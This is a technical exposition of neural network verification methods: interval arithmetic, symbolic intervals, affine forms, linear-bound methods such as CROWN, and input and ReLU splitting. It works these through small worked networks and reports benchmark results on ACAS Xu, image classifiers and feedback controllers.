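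An input can reach an output along many paths through the hidden units, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The true radius depends on the absolute value of the sum of these products, so positive and negative products can cancel. The interval pass adds their absolute values instead, which can make the computed radius too large. The two radii are equal for an output exactly when, for each input with a non-zero radius, all the non-zero path products from that input to that output have the same sign. This is true if no weight is negative, or if only one path connects each input to each output.

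Without its ReLUs, the worked network outputs z₁ − z₂ = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies in [0, 2]. The products along the two paths from x₁ are 1 and −1, which cancel, while both paths from x₂ have product 1. The interval pass gives [0, 2] − [−1, 1] = [−1, 3]. This is twice as wide as the true range, and all the extra width comes from x₁, which does not affect the output.

Krukowski and colleagues calculate how much the computed width typically grows under random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect space without changing any distance. With n units per layer, each layer multiplies the width by about √(2n/π). For n = 100 this factor is about 8, so four layers multiply the computed width by about 4,000. Together, the four layers form a single orthogonal map, so the true factor is still about 8, and the computed bounds are roughly 500 times too wide. The theorem as printed covers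 every sequence of orthogonal matrices, including the identity matrix, which causes no growth, but its proof assumes that the matrices are random.

Applying a ReLU never makes an interval wider, so the widths computed for a ReLU network are at most those of the same network without ReLUs. If the box is small enough that the interval pass finds no unstable ReLU, each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0 everywhere on the box. The network is then affine on the box, and the two formulas for the linear case hold once the rows of the inactive units are set to 0. Halving the input radii then halves both the computed width and the true width, so the excess halves too, but the ratio between the widths does not change.

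### Where the worked network loses precision

The worked network computes y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and its lower limit of −1 comes from combining ReLU(z₁) = 0 with ReLU(z₂) = 1. On the unit square, these values can't occur together, because ReLU(z₁) = 0 requires x₁ = 0 and ReLU(z₂) = 1 requires x₁ = 1. The computed bound still includes the combination because the output layer receives only the hidden units' intervals, which don't show that both units depend on x₁.

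Wang and colleagues describe the same conflict in a small steering network. Its inputs are a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5], its two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and its output is the first minus the second. The steering angle must stay below 20. The hidden intervals are [11, 27] and [5, 11], so the pass returns [0, 22] and the proof fails. An output of 22 would require x to be 6 in the first unit and 4 in the second. Both hidden values are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16].

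### Symbolic intervals

One remedy is to store formulas instead of numbers. Wang and colleagues' verifier, ReluVal, stores each unit's lower and upper bounds as linear expressions in the network's inputs. Terms can cancel when an affine layer combines these expressions, and ReluVal substitutes the limits of the input box only when it needs numbers. For the steering network, it subtracts x + y from 2x + 3y to get x + 2y, then finds the exact range, [6, 16].

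The method loses information at unstable ReLUs. The output of such a unit is not a linear expression in the inputs, so ReluVal replaces it with numerical limits. In the worked network, the first hidden unit keeps the expression x₁ + x₂, but z₂ is unstable, so the second unit's output becomes [0, 1]. The bounds on the network's output are then x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ + x₂, which give [−1, 2] again. Symbolic intervals therefore don't improve this example, although they would remove the whole excess if both ReLUs were stable.

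### Affine forms

Affine arithmetic passes zonotopes through the network instead of boxes, with shared variables ε₁, ε₂ and so on that range over [−1, 1]. For the unit square, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, so

z₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and z₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂.

These two expressions describe the tilted square exactly, because they share ε₁ and ε₂. Affine layers never cause any loss in this representation.

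At an unstable ReLU, the method approximates the output by a straight line and adds a new variable for the error. On [−1, 1], ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. It can therefore be written as 0.25 + 0.5z + 0.25ε₃, with some ε₃ in [−1, 1]. Substituting z₂ and subtracting gives

y = 0.75 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.75ε₂ − 0.25ε₃.

The absolute values of the three variables' coefficients add up to 1.25, so y lies in [−0.5, 2]. This removes half of the excess width. The result depends on the slope of the line, which Krukowski and colleagues leave adjustable. Their recommended setting gives a slope of 1/4 here instead of 1/2, which loosens the bounds to [−0.75, 2].

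Doubleton arithmetic describes a set as x + Cr + Qq, where r and q range over boxes. The term x + Cr represents the linear dependence on the inputs. The term Qq collects the errors from the activation functions in its own coordinate system, which the method can rotate to reduce wrapping. Doubleton arithmetic is exact for affine layers.

### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN, two names for essentially the same analysis, enclose each unstable ReLU between two lines. If the input z lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, then

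αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on this interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is free.

The analysis starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each hidden value by one of its two lines, according to the sign of the value's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. In the worked network, ReLU(z₁) = x₁ + x₂ exactly. For z₂ in [−1, 1], the upper line is (z₂ + 1)/2. Because ReLU(z₂) is subtracted, its upper line gives the lower bound on y:

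y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5.

The lower line gives y ≤ (1 − α)x₁ + (1 + α)x₂, which is at most 2 for every allowed α. The bounds are therefore [−0.5, 2], the same as with affine forms.

The true property y ≥ 0 remains unproved. At (0, 0) the second hidden unit returns 0, but the upper line allows values up to 0.5. A different line would not help, because any upper line must be at least 0 at z = −1 and at least 1 at z = 1, which makes it at least 0.5 at z = 0. Removing the remaining excess requires either more information about how the units depend on one another or a smaller input box.

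A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α by gradient descent to tighten the output bounds, recalculating them at each step. It makes no difference here, because the lower bound on y doesn't depend on α and the upper bound is already exact. In larger networks, the slopes affect both output bounds.

These methods can also give wider bounds than plain intervals. Suppose the output were just ReLU(z₂). An interval pass gives the exact range, [0, 1], but the affine form above gives [−0.5, 1]. With α = 1, the standard choice when u ≥ |l|, the lower line gives a lower limit of −1. A verifier can avoid this by computing both kinds of bounds and intersecting them.

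### What the tighter methods cost

The remedies need more storage and computation because they keep a record of relations:

| Method | Record for each unit | Bounds on y | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | two numbers | [−1, 2] | about two ordinary runs |
| Symbolic intervals | two linear expressions in the inputs | [−1, 2] | grows with the number of inputs |
| Affine forms | a constant and a coefficient for each shared variable | [−0.5, 2] | grows with the inputs and the unstable ReLUs |
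| Linear bounds | two lines, traced back to the inputs | [−0.5, 2] | a backward calculation for every layer with unstable ReLUs |
| α-CROWN | the same, with adjustable slopes | [−0.5, 2] | many repetitions of the linear-bound calculation |

For an image with 784 pixels, a symbolic interval stores 1,570 numbers per unit instead of two. An affine form starts with 785 numbers and gains one for each unstable ReLU in the earlier layers. Doubleton arithmetic multiplies full matrices, and Krukowski and colleagues say its running time grows with the cube of the largest hidden layer's size, so doubling the size of that layer makes the computation take about eight times as long.

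Linear bounds need many backward calculations because the lines for a ReLU depend on the limits l and u of its input. To get tight limits, the verifier must trace each hidden layer back to the inputs before it can bound the next one. In an ACAS Xu network, this takes about 2.75 million multiplications if every layer contains unstable ReLUs. That is roughly 100 times as many as an interval pass, but still very little work for a computer.

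The repeated optimisation in α-CROWN takes longer for large networks. In LeCates and Wu's tests, Luna ran 20 rounds per problem. On a machine with 40 processor cores, it took 1.41 seconds on average for the ACAS Xu problems, including about half a second to start the program. For image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it finished 170 of 200 problems within the 300-second limit. With a graphics processor, it finished all 200, in 13.32 seconds on average. The widths of the bounds also depend on the implementation, because the optimisation can stop at different solutions. On one set of problems, Luna's average width was 43.44, compared with 48.53 for auto_LiRPA, the established program for the same method.

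### Measured differences

Krukowski and colleagues compared plain intervals with affine and doubleton arithmetic on image classifiers. They mixed images from different classes to get inputs near the boundary between two classes, placed a box around each input, and measured the widest output interval. The exact output range of such a network is unknown, so they also ran the network on 1,000 random points from each box and recorded the smallest box containing the results. The true output box must contain this sampled box and lie inside the computed one, so the computed bounds must be nearly exact if the two are close. A large gap means either that the bounds are loose or that the samples missed the extremes, which is likely when the network has hundreds of inputs.

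Affine and doubleton arithmetic gave almost identical widths, well below those of plain intervals. On medium and large networks for handwritten digits, the affine bounds were close to the sampled box. Plain intervals often reached a width of 1 even for modest input boxes, which gives no information because the outputs were probabilities. Affine arithmetic was also orders of magnitude faster than doubleton arithmetic on large networks, and doubleton arithmetic took too long even for a small network on colour photographs. However, the inputs were deliberately difficult, and the gap in width may be smaller for images far from a class boundary.

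Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal's symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain interval arithmetic. The worked network shows that the benefit depends heavily on how many ReLUs are unstable.

A more recent paper, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026), counted the proofs each method completed for a network that reconstructs images from noisy radio signals. Each problem required a proof that the average error per pixel stays below a threshold for every disturbance in a given range. Ten images, five noise levels, seven thresholds between 0.25 and 0.40 and two ways of describing the disturbance made 700 problems. On a network trained to be less sensitive to its inputs, DeepPoly and α-CROWN proved the same 211 problems, in about 0.10 and 0.11 seconds each, and plain intervals proved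 none. Most of the practical gain therefore came from using linear bounds, since the extra optimisation in α-CROWN added no proofs at these thresholds. The counts do not measure how close the interval bounds came to succeeding.

The radio channel rotates all the received signals by the same unknown angle. Giving each signal its own interval loses this relation before the analysis starts, and only 19 of the 211 proofs used separate intervals. For the other 192, Le and colleagues added a layer that computes the rotated signals from one shared rotation. On a smaller network with angles of up to 10°, the shared rotation reduced the bound on the error from about 0.52 to 0.33. With no rotation, the bound was about 0.32, so nearly all the widening came from treating the shared rotation as a separate one for each signal.

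The choice between tighter methods is less clear. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) compares several of them on networks with tanh activations and random weights, 100 of each size. The paper's own method describes each activation by quadratic inequalities and solves a large optimisation problem for each output limit. On the largest networks, with 40 inputs and six hidden layers of 64 units, it took 378 seconds. A zonotope program took 0.12 seconds and gave intervals 29.1% wider on average, while α-CROWN took 21.7 seconds and gave intervals 24.8% wider. But on networks with 10 inputs and six layers of 16 units, α-CROWN's intervals were 24.5% narrower than the quadratic method's. The programs ran on different hardware, so the times are only a rough guide, and trained networks may behave differently from ones with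 random weights.

### Where plain intervals are still used

Computing linear bounds requires initial limits l and u for each ReLU, and an interval pass finds them with the least computation. Luna runs this pass first to identify stable ReLUs. Their outputs need no approximation, so Luna applies its slower calculations only where unstable ReLUs remain. The computed interval always contains the true range, so any ReLU that the pass finds stable is stable. However, wide intervals can make a stable ReLU look unstable, which makes verification slower and less precise but never makes a proof invalid.

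A variant called CROWN-IBP uses the interval limits for all hidden layers and traces only the output back to the inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, this reduces the number of multiplications from about 2.75 million to about 150,000, including the interval pass. The lines are less accurate, so the output bounds are usually wider than full linear bounds.

Khalife and colleagues use intervals to shrink a ReLU network before solving their optimisation problems. They delete every unit whose interval contains no positive values, because it always returns 0, and replace the ReLU with its input wherever the interval contains no negative values. This can save a lot of time, because the running time of their method rises quickly with the number of units. In the tanh experiments with 10 inputs, going from two to six layers of 64 units increased the average time from 10.82 to 300.8 seconds.

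## Splitting the input region into smaller boxes

Output bounds become tighter as the input box shrinks. A verifier that can't prove a property on the whole region can therefore split the region into smaller boxes and try to prove the property on each one. Researchers call this method branch and bound. It works with plain intervals, and today's leading verifiers combine it with linear bounds.

### The bisection algorithm

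The algorithm keeps a list of boxes that still need a proof. At first, the list contains only the original input box.

1. Take a box off the list. If the list is empty, stop with the result "proved".
2. Compute output bounds for the box. If they prove the property there, go back to step 1.
3. Run the network on one point of the box, usually its centre. If the output violates the property, stop and report the point as a counterexample.
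4. Choose a coordinate, cut its interval in half, add the two new boxes to the list and go back to step 1.

Verifiers also limit the running time, the number of cuts or the size of the boxes, and return "unknown" when they reach the limit.

The two halves share the midpoint, so no point of the box falls between them. When the list is empty, the boxes with completed proofs, B₁ to B_N, therefore cover the whole region B. If Yᵢ is the computed output box for Bᵢ, then

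f(B) = f(B₁) ∪ … ∪ f(B_N) ⊆ Y₁ ∪ … ∪ Y_N ⊆ ψ.

No piece depends on another, so many processors can work on them at the same time.

The verifier has to compare each output box with ψ separately. Suppose a system is unsafe when both outputs are at least 1, and two pieces give the output boxes ([0, 0.5], [0, 2]) and ([0, 2], [0, 0.5]). Both are safe, but their hull, ([0, 2], [0, 2]), contains the unsafe point (1, 1).

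### Convergence and the number of boxes

In a linear network, an interval pass multiplies the input widths by the matrix |W_L| … |W₁|, and ReLUs never make an interval wider. For a ReLU network, let K be the sum of the entries in the row of this matrix that belongs to the output in question. If the widest input interval has width w, then

width of the computed output interval ≤ K·w.

In the worked network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), every weight is 1 or −1, so the matrix is (2 2) and K = 4. On the unit square, the computed interval [−1, 2] has width 3, within the limit of 4.

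Suppose the property is written as g ≥ 0, with g included in the network, and that g is at least m on the whole region, where m > 0 is the margin. The computed interval for any piece is at most K·w wide and contains an actual value of g, which is at least m. The interval's lower limit is therefore at least m − K·w, so the pass proves the property on every piece with w ≤ m/K. Bisection reaches this size after finitely many cuts if it keeps cutting every coordinate.

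The number of pieces can be enormous. In a domain where n inputs each range over [0, 1], uniform splitting may need K/m parts per input, or about

(K/m)^n

boxes. With five inputs and K/m = 100, that is 10^10 boxes, as many as there were points in the aircraft test grid of the first section. The boxes, however, leave no gaps.

The algorithm also disproves false properties. If g is negative at some point, it is also negative nearby because g is continuous, so any small enough box containing that point has a centre that violates the property. With a fair choice of coordinates to split, the algorithm can therefore run forever only if the smallest value of g is exactly 0.

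Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, give a similar bound that also covers activations such as the sigmoid. They multiply the norms of the weight matrices by a factor for the steepness of each activation. The norm must be the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The bound would fail with the Euclidean norm, because a 45° rotation has Euclidean norm 1 but makes a square box √2 times as wide.

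The ReluVal paper by Wang and colleagues also includes a convergence proof, in which cutting each input's range into N parts divides the error bound by N. The printed formula joins only the N boxes along the region's diagonal, but covering the whole region takes N^n boxes, where n is the number of inputs.

### Splitting the worked network

Take a piece of the unit square in which x₁ lies in [a, a + h] and x₂ has the lower limit b. The first hidden unit is at least a + b, and the input of the second is at most a + h − b. The computed lower limit on y is therefore

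(a + b) − max(0, a + h − b),

which is the smaller of a + b and 2b − h. The worst pieces are those with b = 0, where the limit is −h. The width of the x₂ interval does not appear in the formula at all.

| Inputs cut into k parts | Boxes | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | −1 |
| only x₁ | k | −1/k |
| only x₂ | k | −1 |
| both | k² | −1/k |

Proving y ≥ −0.1 thus takes 10 boxes if the verifier cuts only x₁ and 100 if it cuts both inputs. The general estimate, with K = 4 and m = 0.1, would allow for 1,600 boxes. Cutting x₂ doesn't help because its two paths to the output both have the product 1, so they cause no excess width. The excess width comes from x₁, whose paths have the products 1 and −1.

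The bisection algorithm can only halve intervals, so it needs 16 boxes of width 1/16 in x₁. That takes 31 interval passes, including those on the larger boxes it tried first. If it alternates between x₁ and x₂ instead, it finishes with 30 boxes after 59 passes. A uniform 16 × 16 grid would have 256 boxes. The algorithm needs far fewer because it stops cutting large boxes away from the edge x₂ = 0 once it proves the property on them.

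### When the margin is zero

The property y ≥ 0 is also true, but y equals 0 along the whole edge x₂ = 0, so the margin is 0. Every piece that touches this edge has a computed lower limit of −h, which is negative however small the piece is, so bisection with plain intervals never finishes.

Linear bounds prove the property on most pieces along the edge, where the second ReLU is stable. But the piece at the corner (0, 0) always contains points on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, so the ReLU stays unstable there. If that piece has sides h and h′, the linear lower bound is −hh′/(h + h′), which is again negative.

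A verifier in this situation eventually returns "unknown". Its user may accept a slightly weaker property, such as y ≥ −0.001, whose proof requires splitting the range of x₁ into 1,000 equal parts. A zero margin doesn't always prevent a proof. For example, a single pass proves that ReLU(x − 2) ≥ 0 on [0, 1], because the computed interval is exactly [0, 0].

### Choosing the coordinate to cut

To choose which input to cut, ReluVal estimates how strongly each one affects the output. The slope of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so an unstable ReLU has the slope interval [0, 1]. Working backwards from the output, ReluVal multiplies the slope intervals by the weights to get an interval for the derivative of the output with respect to each input. It scores each input by multiplying the largest absolute value in its derivative interval by the input's width, then cuts the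 input with the highest score.

This works well for the steering network in the previous section, whose output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) for a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5]. The derivatives are 1 and 2, so the scores are 1·2 = 2 for the distance and 2·4 = 8 for the angle. Halving the angle tightens the plain interval bounds from [0, 22] to [2, 20], while halving the distance gives only [1, 21].

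In the worked network, however, the same rule selects the wrong input. The derivative lies in [0, 1] for x₁ and in [1, 2] for x₂, so x₂ has the higher score, although cutting it doesn't improve the lower bound. The score measures an input's effect on the output, which can differ from its contribution to the excess width. The mistake wastes few cuts, because each one halves the width of x₂, and x₁ soon has the higher score.

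ReluVal avoids even this mistake by checking for monotonicity. The derivative with respect to x₂ is never negative, so y is lowest at x₂ = 0 and highest at x₂ = 1, whatever x₁ is. ReluVal replaces the interval for x₂ by these two values:

- At x₂ = 0, both hidden units receive x₁, which is never negative, so symbolic intervals give y = x₁ − x₁ = 0.
- At x₂ = 1, the second unit receives x₁ − 1, which is never positive, so y = x₁ + 1, which lies in [1, 2].

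The result is the exact range, [0, 2], and it proves y ≥ 0 without a single cut, despite the zero margin.

On the networks Wang and colleagues tested, choosing inputs by score instead of in a fixed order reduced the average number of successive cuts by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96.04%. The running time can fall much more than the number of successive cuts because each additional level of cuts can double the number of boxes. The monotonicity check reduced the running time by 16.91% on average.

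### Cutting only where the property requires it

Xiang and colleagues cut an input box only if its output box overlaps the unsafe outputs, so boxes whose outputs are far from the unsafe ones stay large. An alternative would be to compute a tight description of all possible outputs first and then compare it with the property. The algorithm stops and returns "uncertain" when a box that still needs cutting is no wider than a chosen tolerance. It does not search for counterexamples, and the paper does not specify which coordinate to cut.

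The precondition need not be a box. The algorithm starts from the smallest box around it and discards any piece that contains no permitted input. For example, with the two thermometers whose readings never differ by more than 0.05, it would discard the parts of the unit square far from the diagonal, automatically finding a suitable covering.

In the first experiment, a network with random weights had two inputs in [−5, 5], five hidden layers of 10 units, and two outputs that must not both reach 1. The guided algorithm proved that they don't, using 4,095 boxes in 21.45 seconds. An earlier method by the same group, which cut the region uniformly, needed 111,556 boxes and 294.37 seconds. For a network that predicts the position of a two-joint robot arm, the guided algorithm needed 15 boxes and the uniform method needed 729. Both networks have only two inputs, which is the easiest case for any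 splitting method.

The third experiment used a classifier of 400-pixel images of handwritten digits and allowed only a 3 × 3 patch in one corner to change. For one image, the proof took 512 bisections, about the number needed to halve each of the nine pixels' ranges once (2^9 = 512). Halving each pixel's range once in a 4 × 4 patch would produce 65,536 boxes, but no proof exists in this case because a change to that patch makes the network classify a 2 as a 1.

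### Splitting on unstable ReLUs

If every pixel of a 784-pixel image can change and all pixels contribute equally to the output width, halving one pixel's interval reduces the width bound by only about 0.06%. Halving the bound requires halving every interval, which produces 2^784 boxes. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so if they contribute equally, halving one interval reduces the bound by 10%, and halving all five produces 32 boxes.

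On a digit classifier with two layers of 512 units, ReluVal proved robustness for 956 of 1,000 images when each pixel could change by at most 1, apparently on the scale from 0 to 255. It proved robustness for only 721 when the limit was 2, and the number fell quickly as the limit increased further.

For such networks, verifiers split on unstable ReLUs instead. They choose a ReLU with input z and treat z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. N unstable ReLUs lead to at most 2^N cases, however many inputs the network has. Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU, the remaining problem is a linear program, which it can solve exactly. The search therefore ends even when the margin is 0.

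The worked network has one unstable ReLU on the unit square, so two cases are enough. As in the calculation of its exact image, y is 2x₂ if x₁ ≥ x₂, and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. Both expressions are nonnegative on the square, which proves y ≥ 0.

Plain intervals don't get any tighter in the first case. The inputs with x₁ ≥ x₂ form a triangle, and the smallest box around it is the full square, so the pass returns [−1, 2] again. To benefit from ReLU splits, a verifier has to keep the formulas and the conditions that define each case. β-CROWN, an extension of α-CROWN, does this by adding each condition to the linear bounds with an adjustable multiplier.

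The order of the splits matters here too. In a small example from Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, a network computes

−ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

for x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], and the verifier looks for outputs of at most −0.5. If it splits on the first ReLU, the case 2x₁ ≤ 0 makes x₁ − x₂ negative or 0 as well. Both ReLUs then return 0, and this case is finished. If it starts with the second ReLU, the case x₁ ≤ x₂ leaves the first one unstable and needs another split.

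### Learning which ReLU to split

Most verifiers use one fixed rule to choose which ReLU to split next. Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning, which relies on rewards and penalties, to train a program to make this choice. The program receives each ReLU's bounds, its scores under several existing rules, and the current depth of the search. The penalty for a choice is the number of further splits it leads to, divided by the largest number possible. The program first learned to imitate the existing rules and then practised on its own. Training took about two hours and used roughly 5% of the problems.

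The experiments ran Marabou, a verifier built on a constraint solver, on one processor, with a one-hour limit per problem. The learned rule solved 147 of 170 ACAS Xu safety problems, while the best fixed rule solved 145. With unfinished runs counted as one hour, it averaged 693 seconds per problem, compared with 771 for the fastest fixed rule. On 2,970 robustness problems, the learned rule solved 2,848, compared with 2,826 for a fixed rule, and took 5.9% less time on average.

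These gains are small, but they add up over many problems on the same networks. Saving 78 seconds on each of 170 problems amounts to about 3.7 hours, more than the training took. Swisa and Katz leave open whether the learned choices transfer to other networks.

### Cuts along slanted lines

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) combines input splitting with ReLU splitting. A hyperplane is the set of points where a linear expression equals a constant, such as a line in two dimensions. Their tool, DCut, cuts along the hyperplane where the input of an unstable ReLU changes sign, whereas ordinary cuts are parallel to the axes.

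One example is ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), which equals the larger of x and y on the unit square. The true maximum is 1, but intervals give an upper limit of 2 and linear bounds give 1.5. Proving that the output is at most 1 is a zero-margin problem. Cuts parallel to the axes never solve it, because the piece at the corner (1, 1) always contains points on both sides of the line y = x, but a single cut along that line does.

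To keep using boxes, DCut changes the coordinates to x′ = (y − x)/√2 and y′ = (x + y)/√2, so that the slanted cut becomes x′ = 0. It adds a layer to the network that converts x′ and y′ back to x and y. The half with y ≥ x is a triangle, and the smallest box around it in the new coordinates is still too large, so the bound there remains 1.5. But the second ReLU is active in this half. DCut uses this fact in the original coordinates, where the output simplifies to x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1.

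In deeper networks, the input of a ReLU is generally not a linear expression, and DCut has only linear lower and upper bounds for it. A cut then produces up to three pieces: one where the ReLU is active, one where it is inactive, and one between them where it may still be unstable.

On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed fewer pieces than ReluVal for 93.53% of the problems. In one case it completed the proof with 64 pieces instead of 33,000. But it was faster for only 11.58% of them, because it solves linear programs to find the limits of each new piece. Hjort and Rezine compared it only with ReluVal, a tool from 2018.

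### Clipping the boxes

Linear bounds often prove a property on part of a box even when they fail on the whole. Most verifiers ignore this partial result and split the box anyway. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the partial result to remove most of the part where the property is already proved.

Suppose the aim is to prove y ≥ −0.1 for the worked network. On the unit square, the linear bound from the previous section is

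y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

It proves the property wherever the right-hand side is at least −0.1. That leaves the region where 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≤ 0.4. Since neither input is negative, x₁ is at most 0.8 and x₂ at most 0.267 in that region, so the verifier can shrink the square to the box ([0, 0.8], [0, 0.267]). This removes 79% of the area without a cut.

New linear bounds for the smaller box give y ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.2, and clipping with this bound shrinks the box to ([0, 0.4], [0, 0.057]). The linear lower bound on that box is −0.05, which completes the proof after three calculations and no cuts. But clipping doesn't solve the zero-margin problem. When we try to prove y ≥ 0, the same steps reduce the upper limit of x₂ to 1/3, 1/7, 1/15 and so on, but never to 0.

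Zhou, Chavez and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. With one linear condition, a short formula gives the limits of the smallest box that contains the remaining region. Their second method, complete clipping, uses the condition directly to tighten the bounds on individual units, instead of replacing the region with a box. This takes more computation but loses less precision.

On a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of pieces by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but reduced the time only from 115 to 84 seconds. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, it halved the number of pieces but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping took 1,166 seconds. Clipping helped most clearly in a hard stability proof about a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish in three days. Relaxed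 clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion pieces, and complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion pieces.

Clipping also works with ReLU splits, since each split adds a condition that is at least approximately linear in the inputs. On a set of robustness problems with small colour photographs in 100 classes, adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of problems proved from 119 to 126, out of at most 168 that could be proved.

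### ACAS Xu from 2018 to 2026

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so they suit input splitting well. The first comparison was between ReluVal and Reluplex, the constraint solver that Katz and colleagues had used to verify the networks in 2017. Wang and colleagues give the total times for 15 properties, including these five:

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | more than 123 hours | 4.1 hours |
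| 2 | 34 | 34.3 hours | 32.6 hours |
| 6 | 1 | 61.2 hours | 47 seconds |
| 7 | 1 | more than 24 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 1 | 6.6 hours | 11 seconds |

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. The speed-up ranged from almost none for the second property to more than 24,000 times for one they had added to the original ten, which took ReluVal about 0.1 seconds and Reluplex 43 minutes. ReluVal also checked the pieces of the input region in parallel.

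The same splitting can show where a network is safe. For a property that should hold at distances from 400 to 10,000 feet, with the other four inputs fixed, ReluVal split the range into 262,144 pieces. It found no violations below 6,402 feet but found some above that.

By 2025, the same benchmark took minutes. α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound, won that year's VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, and Clip-and-Verify is part of it. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report these totals for ACAS Xu:

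| Method | Properties proved | Total time | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 138 | 281 seconds | 7.2 million |
| with relaxed clipping | 139 | 150 seconds | 2.6 million |
| with complete clipping | 139 | 169 seconds | 1.5 million |

Relaxed clipping averages about one second per proof. In the competitions of 2021 to 2024, seven other tools proved between 70 and 139 properties. One of them, nnenum, also proved 139, in 213 seconds. The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware may differ. However, ACAS Xu no longer separates the best tools by what they can prove.

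ACAS Xu problems can still be hard for some tools. Marabou, with one processor and the learned splitting rule, left 23 of 170 problems unsolved after an hour each. In the 2026 tests, DCut finished about 91% of its ACAS Xu problems within 10 seconds on a 16-core processor, and its longest run took 146 seconds.

### Splitting in feedback systems

At each step, a network that controls a machine takes the machine's state, such as its position and speed, as input and outputs an action, which changes the state for the next step. Proving that the machine stays safe for 50 steps means passing a box of initial states through the network and the machine's equations of motion 50 times, and each pass widens the bounds further.

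The obvious approach is to split the box of initial states. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also splits the states at later steps. For example, its program, CLIPPER, might divide the possible speeds at step 15 into a lower and an upper half. Every path the machine can take passes through at least one half, so a proof for each half covers them all. CLIPPER has to recompute the bounds from step 15 onwards for each half. It can also split on the controller's ReLUs, and it chooses among these splits by estimating how much each would improve the final bound.

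Akinwande and colleagues compared the two ways of splitting states on two benchmarks, with a limit of 96 pieces each. For a unicycle-like vehicle, splitting later states as well made the volume of the final set 27% smaller and took 25% longer. For a system that controls a vehicle's orientation, it made the volume 40% smaller and took 15% longer.

In a wider test, CLIPPER produced results for 10 of 12 benchmark problems, while CORA, the next best tool, produced results for eight. CORA was faster on three problems in which the set of possible states rotates as the vehicle turns. For example, it took 13 seconds on the unicycle problem, while CLIPPER took 79. CORA stores sets as zonotopes, which can rotate with the vehicle. CLIPPER reports an upright box for each step, so it is subject to the wrapping effect and needs more splits to compensate.

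## Which networks interval analysis can verify

Splitting tightens the bounds for a finished network by running more passes. Another option is to choose weights for which a single pass gives tight bounds. Two formulas for the same function can have different interval bounds, as 2x − x and x do, so excess width depends on both the function and how the network computes it. This raises the question of whether every function has a network with tight bounds.

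### A positive answer for every continuous function

The universal approximation theorem of 1989 states that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact region as closely as desired. It covers only single inputs, but Baader, Mirman and Vechev extended it to interval bounds for ReLU networks in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019). Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues then proved the interval version for most other activation functions.

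Let f be a continuous function on a compact region C, and let δ > 0 be the permitted error. The theorem says that there is a network N with the following property. For every box B in C, let l and u be the smallest and largest values of f on B, and let [p, q] be the output interval of a single pass through N. Then

|p − l| ≤ δ and |q − u| ≤ δ.

The same network works for every box, whatever its size. If B is a single point, the statement reduces to the classical theorem.

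Half of the result follows from the classical theorem and soundness. The classical theorem gives a network N that is within δ of f at every point. At the point of B where f equals l, N returns at most l + δ, and a sound interval must include that value, so p ≤ l + δ. The same argument gives q ≥ u − δ. The difficult part is keeping the interval from extending too far outwards.

The interval encloses the outputs of N, which can differ slightly from those of f. If f ranges over [0, 2] on B and δ is 0.1, the pass may return [0.05, 1.95]. That result is sound for N, although it omits some values of f.

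Wang and colleagues call an activation function squashable if it never decreases and levels off at different values on the left and right. An activation function also qualifies if a small network of units that use it can produce a function with those properties. The sigmoid and tanh qualify directly. The ReLU keeps growing on the right, but ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) equals 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. The same formula works for several smooth functions similar to the ReLU.

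Suppose an ideal continuous classifier gives values below 0.5 for one class and above 0.5 for the other, and never reaches 0.5 within the boxes around a finite set of images. Its values on those boxes then stay at least some margin m > 0 away from 0.5. For any δ smaller than m, the theorem gives a network that assigns the same labels to these images, and one interval pass per image proves that the network is robust on the whole box.

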